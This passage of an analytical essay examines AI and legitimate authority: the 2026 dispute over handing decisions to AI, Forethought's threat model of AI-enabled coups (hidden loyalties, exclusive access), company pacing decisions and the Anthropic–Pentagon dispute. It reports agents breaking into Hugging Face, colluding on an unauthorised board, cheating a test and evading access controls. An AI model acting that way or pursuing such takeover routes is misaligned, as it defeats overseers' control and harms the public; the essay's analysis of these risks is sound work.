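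Hypothetical answers can also understate support. In Wolfenschiessen, the later vote was more favourable than the answers to the survey about payments.

Once Albania's system works, officials could run a better test by randomly assigning similar tenders to AI-assisted or ordinary evaluation, then comparing how many firms bid and how many losing bidders appeal. Fewer appeals would be a good sign only if firms were free to appeal.

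### The dispute of November 2026

Some people expect superintelligence to do far more than score tenders. On 25 November 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that many people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, some employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, think people will, and should, hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. The report also mentioned an Anthropic slide from several years ago, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic disputed the portrayal, saying that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

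Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He added that his argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

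On this view, good results cannot make up for a lack of input legitimacy. The objection applies equally to a small group that uses AI to act on everyone's behalf without their authorization. Amodei says he has also written against AI companies usurping power.

He has mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, but he treated governing as a separate matter. In politics, he sees AI as an aid that could help citizens find common ground. The distinction is useful, but the two overlap, since evaluating a tender is a particular task that also decides who receives public money.

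Rival companies publicly took the other side. Earlier that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei accused some competitors of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much as Anthropic's.

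The extent of the real disagreement is unclear. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic's rivals gain if the public sees it as the company that wants machines in charge. The reports also conflate the belief that people will hand over decisions to AI with the belief that they should, though someone who expects a handover may be trying to prevent it. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, told Axios that the idea was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that only some of them thought it was good.

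Other critics thought the executives were arguing about the wrong decision. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. According to Common Dreams, he wanted democratic government to set the agenda instead of the industry. The newsletter Obsolete went further, arguing that no public had ever agreed to the attempt to build machines that could replace human labour, and that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build them at all.

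The companies have mostly asked people *how* AI should behave. For example, Anthropic worked with a non-profit to convene about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it gives Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. Obsolete also quotes a February 2026 podcast interview in which Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to those principles. He said he would not do this today "because the legislative process is so slow". This is in some tension with his later claim that legitimacy should never give way to efficiency, although in the interview he was discussing one company's document, not the government of a country.

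Defenders of the companies can reply that electorates almost never vote on inventions. They elect legislatures, which can regulate or prohibit a technology, and members of the British Parliament and the US Congress have proposed bans on superintelligence. That reply would be enough for a new kind of phone, but it is weaker for a technology that its own makers think could cause human extinction, since a legislature's failure to act in time is poor evidence that the people who bear the risk accept it. Obsolete objects that a few technologists might permanently hand decisions to machines for everyone else. It does not object to individuals handing over particular decisions.

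### Authority whose reasons people cannot follow

John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that letting AI govern would be a problem even if the public voted for it, because legitimate authority requires that people can understand and contest the reasons for decisions. The more a government relies on algorithms too complex to follow, the less people can do either, even when the decisions improve.

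Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need to know the rules in advance so they can adjust what they do, and need reasons afterwards so they can challenge a mistake. A firm that learns only that it scored 77.5 doesn't know whether to cut its price next time or to appeal. In Bovens's terms, the forum cannot judge the answers to its questions.

The best reply is that people are hard to understand too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect a double standard, because nobody can see what goes on in an official's brain, and the reasons officials give may not be the ones that moved them. For example, an evaluator who favours a cousin will not say so in the report. Outsiders can still check whether the stated reasons support the decision under published rules, and they can check an AI's stated reasons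 in the same way.

People also seem to respond to reasons from a machine. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two experiments in which the public generally thought human judges fairer than AI judges. But an AI judge that offered a hearing and gave a decision people could interpret seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither. (People can, of course, find a process fair and be wrong.)

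The reply works well for tenders, where the criteria can be public and a competitor can recalculate the score. It works less well where people disagree about the goal and the results take decades to appear. If a superintelligent system recommended a new economic policy, citizens might be unable to follow the argument and have to wait 20 years to see whether it was right. They could keep the formal power to reject the advice but have no good way to tell when to use it. A second AI could check the first, but citizens would then need grounds for trusting the second.

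## The scenario of an AI-enabled coup

Citizens can overrule a government's AI, or vote out the government, only as long as enough officials and soldiers will carry out the citizens' decision. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if AI replaced those officials and soldiers. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power by using AI in place of human supporters. The group might be a head of state with a few aides, some senior officers, or the leaders of a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable AI models of its time).

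No AI-enabled coup has ever happened, so the report's scenario analysis can't be tested against real cases. It is based on how past coups worked and what AI may be able to do in future, and readers can examine its assumptions. Davidson and his co-authors call the risk "alarmingly high", but think early countermeasures could make it very low.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and workers to pay for it. All of them can refuse, and according to Forethought, people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Soldiers rarely even attempt a coup in mature democracies, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

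Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does so is about 1 in 23,000. If the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to 90 per cent.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Soldiers' decisions depend on what they see other soldiers do, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take power because the rest of the army believed the coup had already succeeded. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is therefore a much stronger check on coups in countries where they expect one another to refuse.

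Copies of a single AI model would probably tend to make the same decision, so plotters who used a million copies might face little more risk of refusal than plotters who used one. This uniformity could also help the defenders. If a model reliably refused illegal orders, every copy would refuse them, whereas no army can guarantee that all its soldiers would.

The AI in these scenarios is far more capable than anything that existed when the report came out in April 2025. It surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that do the work of soldiers and labourers. The authors note that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI might arrive within five or ten years. They calculate that if AI systems were as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies. Each copy would work about five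 times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion human workers. This estimate depends heavily on the efficiency assumption. Physical work would also require large advances in robotics, and no army has yet replaced its soldiers with machines.

### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three things that would make a coup more likely once AI was this capable.

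The most visible risk is **loyalty to one leader**, where a government might deploy AI systems that put one person's orders ahead of the law. This could happen without a plot. In one of the report's examples, a country facing a rival power hurries to buy robots that replace soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. A demand for obedience would sound reasonable because a head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces. A rule for a constitutional crisis is also hard to write, because different authorities disagree about what is legal.

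AI systems could also have **hidden loyalties**, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. An army might buy such a system in good faith. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal a goal, but the authors describe the deception that training could produce in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. They worry more about a future in which one company is far ahead of everyone else. Only that company's own AI might be good enough to inspect its products, so the company would in effect be checking itself.

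Finally, a few people could gain **exclusive access** to the most powerful systems. Rising costs may leave fewer companies able to compete, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Inside each project, AI could replace the researchers who now use the best models and know what they can do. Companies already use some models internally for months before releasing them. If AI development sped up greatly, internal models could become far more capable than public ones in that time, and outsiders might not know.

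These conditions reinforce one another. For example, a leader with sole access to the best AI could use it to judge whether the army's systems would obey an illegal order.

The report describes several ways a coup could then unfold. A leader might command military AI directly, rely on its hidden loyalty, or hack it to take control. These three routes require armed forces that already depend on autonomous systems. A company or official with a very large technical lead might not need such forces, because they could secretly build a new one.

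A head of state could also use AI to seize power without soldiers, by removing the checks on him one at a time. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them use those powers fully, for instance by enforcing minor laws only against opponents. DOGE still needed employees of the Department of Veterans Affairs to review contracts, and some of them later told reporters and inspectors what had happened. An AI workforce might include no such witnesses unless its makers had designed it to report misconduct.

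### Power through wealth and control of information

Hadshar has since put more weight on slower changes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that she and Davidson disagree about how central seizures of power are. She suspects that a seizure would often come at the end of a long, messy process, and that by then the world might have changed so much that defences designed for today's governments would no longer apply.

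One of the slower routes to power she describes is through wealth. Today even a billionaire has trouble turning money into work, because people have particular skills, refuse some tasks and are hard to coordinate in large numbers. Someone who owned an AI could buy computing power and run more copies of it. Wealth would then produce power more quickly, which would help produce more wealth.

In the extreme case, one company or country might outgrow the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours notes that no company now earns as much as 1 per cent of global output. Suppose one reached 1 per cent, then doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent. It would produce 99 per cent of the world's output after about 14 years. If it grew by 30 per cent a year, this would take about 40 years. Rivals, suppliers and tax authorities would have to leave it alone throughout, so the scenario is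 more plausible if growth is extremely fast. Hadshar regards it as speculative.

Gaining power through information depends less on one actor getting so far ahead. People might increasingly rely on AI advisers to make sense of a fast-changing world, and their advice might favour the companies that built them, by design or through carelessness. Someone with much better AI could also lobby every member of a legislature with arguments and offers tailored to each. Even without deception, those with the best AI would understand events sooner than everyone else.

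Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that people have always worried about misinformation. She cited research finding that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream outlets and are harder to persuade of falsehoods than many assume. Hadshar agreed that the problem might not get worse, since AI can check facts as well as invent them. But she expects AI assistants to come between people and the news, and she worries more about journalists and judges, whose work is to notice abuses of power, than about the general public. She identifies who most needs reliable tools, but does not show that they will be fooled.

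These routes could leave elections in place. Hadshar imagines a future United States in which nobody has a job and the candidate who promises the most generous state payments wins. The parties use AI from large technology companies to choose their candidates, and the AI favours people who approve of those companies. Voters grow richer and have little reason to complain, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

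### Citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers

The slower routes assume that governments listen to citizens because they need citizens' labour and taxes. Ball argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that the modern state grew out of a long series of bargains, because rulers needed people willing to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, and taxes on data centres could replace taxes on wages. Citizens might then have little to bargain with, even if they kept the right to vote. Ball's employer, OpenAI, could gain a great deal of power in such a future, but he was writing in his own name and says that no company should control the economy.

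States that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what could happen. Political scientists speak of a "resource curse", in which governments that draw their revenue from natural resources become less accountable to the people they no longer need to tax. Citing figures from memory, Hadshar put oil's share of government revenue at about 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the state as its own property, and about 70 per cent in the Gulf states, where few people have a political voice. She put it at about 30 per cent in Norway, a secure democracy.

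Norway may have escaped the resource curse because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived. If so, other established democracies have reason to hope. But it may have escaped because most of its revenue still comes from elsewhere, in which case a country whose economy runs almost entirely on AI would be in much greater danger. There are too few comparable countries to tell which explanation is right.

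The labour argument also has gaps. Retired and unemployed people can vote in every democracy, so a person's political voice does not depend directly on their work. Defenders can answer that the state still depends on workers as a group. But that dependence does not guarantee political rights, since slave economies relied on the labour of people who had none. Being needed gives workers some leverage, but they must also be free to withhold their labour.

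Hadshar accepts that many people value political equality for its own sake, and she does not expect the United States to abolish the vote. But she doubts that it is safe to rely on this value instead of on people's leverage, partly because only a minority of the world's people live in democracies now. People who live on state payments cannot strike, and an uprising against an army of machines could not win by persuading soldiers to change sides.

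If AI can do office work before robots can do manual work, plumbers and builders could become more valuable for a time. Hadshar sees this as a chance to strengthen institutions while many people still have bargaining power.

### Why a small ruling group may neglect collective problems

Selectorate theory gives a reason to doubt that accepting less accountability from empowered small groups would bring quicker solutions to collective problems, a trade some defenders of such groups might accept. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that rulers mainly want to stay in power. The "selectorate" is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler, and the "winning coalition" is the part of it whose support the ruler needs. The coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy, but only a few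 generals in a military dictatorship.

A ruler can reward these supporters with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean air, or with private payments that go only to them. Suppose the ruler has a budget of 100, enough to buy either a public good worth 1 to every person in the country or a private payment of 100/*W* to each of *W* supporters. The supporters prefer the public good only if 100/*W* is less than 1, so *W* must exceed 100.

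Suppose 1,000 people live in this country. The public good costs 100 and is worth 1 to each of them, or 1,000 in total. A ruler who needs only ten supporters will still pay them the 100 instead, because each supporter gets 10 in cash and would get only 1 from the public good. The country as a whole is 900 worse off.

If the public good matters more to each person, it wins at a lower *W*. A public good worth *v* to each person wins when *W* exceeds 100/*v*. The last column of the table shows a public good worth 20 to everyone, such as protection from a deadly epidemic.

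| Supporters the ruler needs | Private payment to each | Public good worth 1 to each person | Public good worth 20 to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | Ruler pays supporters | Ruler pays supporters |
| 10 | 10 | Ruler pays supporters | Ruler provides it |
| 100 | 1 | No difference | Ruler provides it |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | Ruler provides it | Ruler provides it |

A small ruling group therefore has good reason to deal with a danger that threatens its own members, which gives some support to the view that one AI project could be trusted to prevent human extinction. It has much less reason to deal with problems that its members can escape. Such a group could easily impose the earlier measure with 990 winners and ten losers, but it would gain nothing by doing so if none of the winners were its supporters, and it would have a reason to protect the losers if they were.

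An AI workforce could reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs to almost none. The theory would then predict little more about the ruler's behavior, because a ruler who needs nobody can spend the budget on anything. Such a ruler might be generous, and some autocrats have built good public services without needing broad support. Scholars also dispute how much of the evidence for the theory reflects the size of the coalition rather than other features of democracy. Still, anyone who expects a small group to solve problems for everyone else needs to explain why the group would stay motivated to do so.

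### What the Hugging Face attack showed

These scenarios assume that a leader can control an AI workforce. An incident in July 2026 suggests this may be difficult. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

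About 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to work in its own isolated environment. About 700 joined the attack. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

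This incident is evidence about whether people can control AI agents, because the agents belonged to a leading AI company and did something the company had neither ordered nor allowed. It is not evidence of a coup, since no person was trying to gain power and the agents appear to have been pursuing a better score. But a plotter who told a thousand such agents to seize a ministry could not be confident that they would do that and nothing else. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so the problem does not seem limited to OpenAI.

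The attack also gives limited support to one premise of the coup scenario, that many agents can pursue a forbidden project together without human help. Around 500 of the agents on the board did not join, but the number alone does not show whether they refused or were busy with something else. The evidence comes from an inquiry in which the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

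Poor control of AI systems would not necessarily prevent a coup. Forethought points out that a plotter might fail to notice that an AI system had goals of its own. The coup could then succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. Obvious misbehaviour, like the attack on Hugging Face, is more likely to put plotters off. AI companies have strong reasons to correct it, but making agents obey their operators also makes them more useful to an operator who wants to seize power. Agents that put the law ahead of their operator would avoid this problem, if their makers could specify what the law requires in a crisis.

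### Will power stay distributed?

Many people doubt that one group could carry out an AI-enabled coup, because so many others would want to stop it. Voters, rival companies, most politicians and most of the very rich would lose from it. 80,000 Hours adds that AI may be less powerful than the scenario requires. Competition could give everyone similar systems, and people who distrust AI may be slow to deploy it.

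Hadshar takes the point about shared interests seriously. But existing checks on power developed over centuries to deal with people, and she is not sure they would work against vast numbers of AI workers acting much faster. The people who could object might also be distracted by unemployment or the threat of war. Some could be bought off, because anyone who owned capital might become very rich. She adds that AI companies and governments are already competing for the lead, even though most of them will lose.

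Qureshi pointed out that military procurement is slow, with established suppliers and resistance to new technology. Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years under the pressure of war. A long delay might even make matters worse if an army that had never learned to vet AI systems had to adopt them in a hurry. Slow procurement is therefore a protection only if armed forces use the time to test such systems thoroughly before they need them.

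### Does the scenario depend on a large lead?

Some versions of the scenario work only if one project is far ahead of all the others, perhaps because its AI has begun to improve itself very quickly. They fail if progress is slower or rivals keep up. Hadshar agrees that secretly building up a private force would require such a lead. She says a head of state could fill the army with personally loyal AI without one, since several competing companies could supply the systems. The table shows whether the other routes require a large lead.

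| Route | Does it need one actor to be far ahead? | Does it need AI in the armed forces or government? |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to a head of state | No | Yes |
| Hidden loyalties | No, but a lead makes them harder to detect | Yes |
| Hacking military AI | Yes, in hacking ability | Yes |
| Secret build-up of force | Yes | No |
| Outgrowing the world economy | Yes | No |
| Loss of citizens' economic leverage | No | No, but it needs AI to do most work |
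| Control of information | No, but unequal access makes it easier | No |

Competition among AI companies is a good defence against a coup by one of them, but a poor one against a coup by a government that buys from them all. It would also do little for citizens' bargaining power, because ten equally strong companies could replace human workers as thoroughly as one.

### Would concentrated power reduce other dangers?

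Concentration might bring some benefits. A single developer would have no rival to race against, war between great powers would be impossible if only one were left, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. Ball thinks decentralisation can also produce the wrong balance of power, if any malicious individual can easily harm millions of people.

80,000 Hours does not claim to know whether concentrating power would increase or reduce these other dangers overall, but it argues that regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could reduce them without putting one group in charge. Any benefits of concentration would come only after one group had won, and the struggle to win could itself be dangerous, because competitors would take greater risks if they expected the losers to lose everything.

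A bad outcome might also be unusually hard to reverse. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and the Soviet Union had to compete with countries that were run differently. A regime that dominated the world would have no such rivals, and an AI system could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler died. Hadshar is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, but thinks such a regime would be worth preventing even if it lasted only ten years.

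### Could warnings make matters worse?

Publicity about AI-enabled coups may give ambitious people ideas. It may also start a scramble, because someone who expects a rival to seize power has a reason to move first. Critch made the same objection to plans for a pivotal act. Hadshar takes the danger seriously enough to have changed her profile for 80,000 Hours. She first wrote it about AI-enabled coups, then changed the subject to extreme power concentration, which is duller, partly so that fewer people would fight about it. She also advises researchers not to publish detailed new methods.

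Avoiding discussion of AI-enabled coups is also risky. Most people would oppose a coup, but they can prepare to resist one only if they know what to look for. General warnings and work on safeguards probably help defenders more than plotters, while a detailed plan might help plotters more.

Safeguards against one group can also strengthen another. Government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company harder, but gives officials more control over the technology they would need for their own coup. Checks that weaken the companies could also remove an obstacle to an abusive government. Hadshar sees no firm answer on whether to trust companies or the government more. She expects that if people had to choose between the US government and Google as dictator of the world, some would say "definitely" the government, because it is more representative and faces stronger checks, while others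 would say "definitely" Google, because they think it is more competent.

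## AI companies deciding the pace and the permitted uses of AI

Frontier AI companies already make decisions that affect everyone. Each decides when to train its next model and sets the terms on which customers may use it. As of early December 2026, the United States had no national law limiting how fast these companies could develop AI.

The losses from slowing down would fall mainly on the AI companies, which would give up sales and perhaps their lead over rivals, while everyone would share the gain in safety. In the earlier example, the ten losers could only vote or lobby against the measure. Here the companies that would lose also decide whether to slow down.

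No company can slow the whole field alone. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier example of two developers racing to build AI. Because a company can speed up without anyone else's agreement, the least cautious one can set the pace for the rest, as with the unilateralist's curse.

### The decisions of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the policy's pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under the policy's rules, the board could approve changes after consulting a trust that the company had set up, so no public body had to agree.

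The change made sense in a race, but it also showed that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it looks expensive.

In June one of Anthropic's founders wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. The same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards.

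In July, AI company staff asked governments, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", for a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in capability, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the call. After the attack on Hugging Face the same month, both companies paused some of their work. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Each company added safeguards, decided for itself that they were sufficient, and resumed work.

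In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed substantially slowing AI as "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). By September he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

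His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators, the only step Anthropic committed to. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the rival xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Later in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent evaded controls on its internet access.

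The Trump administration refused to slow the industry. Shortly before Amodei's essay came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. By his argument, countries face the same dilemma as the companies.

| Month | Decision | Who made it | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
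| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| June | Two Anthropic models go offline | US Commerce Department | The department, or a court |
| August | Both companies pause some training | Each company | Each company |
| September | OpenAI pauses training again | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| November | Anthropic delays its next model | Anthropic | Anthropic |

### Anthropic's delay and the law it asked for

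On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and more than 100 employees were moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

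The delay may have cost Anthropic less than expected. The company had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to the article's Chinese edition, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Other news that day also favoured the shares, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay. But Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down could help AI companies financially, because each more capable model costs far more to build. A shared slowdown might then hurt their suppliers more. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, does not think the industry needs one.

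In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also outlined a federal law with five elements:

- Companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block a dangerous release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
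- A speed limit would slow the use of new models to build their successors.
- A regulator would set levels of capability beyond which companies could not train or deploy models without specified safeguards.

The speed limit would begin with a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. A company that takes three months to build each generation of AI with the help of the last could produce four generations a year. With a 90-day wait between generations and no progress during the wait, it would produce two. In practice it would keep working with its older models, so the slowdown would be smaller.

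A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different limit, on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to prove its safeguards at one level before moving to the next. OpenAI suggested tracking ability by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that companies calculate this measure differently. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limit or what would happen to a company that broke it, so their proposal lacked what Bovens calls a forum.

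An AI company can speed up without asking anyone, but companies that want to slow down together may need the government's permission, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products could break antitrust law. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Amodei does not explain why he expects Anthropic to notice in time that it should stop. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that the company had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly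 on track to". This is consistent with Amodei's belief that safe AI is possible, but it makes a promise to stop harder to rely on when the company alone decides whether to stop.

### The dispute with the Department of Defense

Companies also restrict how customers use their models, which led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

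The talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. He issued the formal determination on 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) said in its appeals court brief that it did not receive the document until 19 March.

Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts.

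| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chains |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: let the designation stand for the time being |
| Main ruling | August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
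| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The difference in wording explains much of the split. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the Washington judges did not dispute that Anthropic lacked a bad motive. The majority held that the 2018 law did not require one, while the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it did.

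The courts disagreed more directly about the Pentagon's motive, although they had the same facts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Washington court also accepted that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before a company loses business, but called this a harmless error.

The California order still blocks the first designation but does not affect the second. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive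 in three major cases since 2018.

### May a supplier refuse an elected government?

Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche stated the government's view in April, writing that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. If each supplier wrote its own rules, the armed forces would have to follow private policies that no legislature had approved.

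The Pentagon also argued that soldiers could die if a model refused to work during combat. It told the court that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivering it. The judges still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). An army has good reason to worry about this, since Forethought identifies hidden loyalties in military AI as one route to a coup.

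But Forethought's analysis also supports Anthropic. If AI replaces soldiers and officials who might refuse an abusive order, a supplier may be one of the few parties left that can refuse. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, urged the court to reconsider, arguing that no company can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

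The two views are easier to reconcile when the dispute is only about a sale. A company can refuse to sell a product without limits on its use, and the government can then decline to buy it. Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the Pentagon could simply not buy Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The supply-risk designation went further by restricting what other companies could use in Pentagon work. The government can answer that a risky component is just as dangerous when a contractor installs it. That argument supports excluding Claude from sensitive systems, but it is a weaker reason to skip the required procedure.

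A supplier's refusal is a fragile check. It fails if a rival accepts the same contract, and the supplier can abandon its limits as easily as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause. The refusal did, however, make the Pentagon's demand public, which let Congress and voters question it.

Congress could settle the matter by legislating on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's two limits matter only where the law would otherwise allow the use, so there the company was applying a stricter rule than the legislature's. That is hard to defend as a permanent arrangement, but easier to defend until the law addresses what cheap AI labour lets a government do.

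### Who can overrule the executives

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main body meant to keep the company to its mission. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust had five members with no financial stake in the company and would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of the board, which can replace the chief executive. The trustees choose their own successors, so they do not answer to the public. They cannot order a pause themselves, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change their powers without their consent.

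At OpenAI, the corresponding body is a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26 per cent of the business and the right to appoint and remove the business's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the business, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the closest thing in either arrangement to a forum that voters control, because they are elected. They agreed conditions for the reorganisation and can go to court if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose.

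OpenAI's previous board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make the decision last, because it needed staff and investors to keep the company going. An AI workforce would weaken employees' leverage, which could make a board more effective against an executive, or make an executive less dependent on everyone else.

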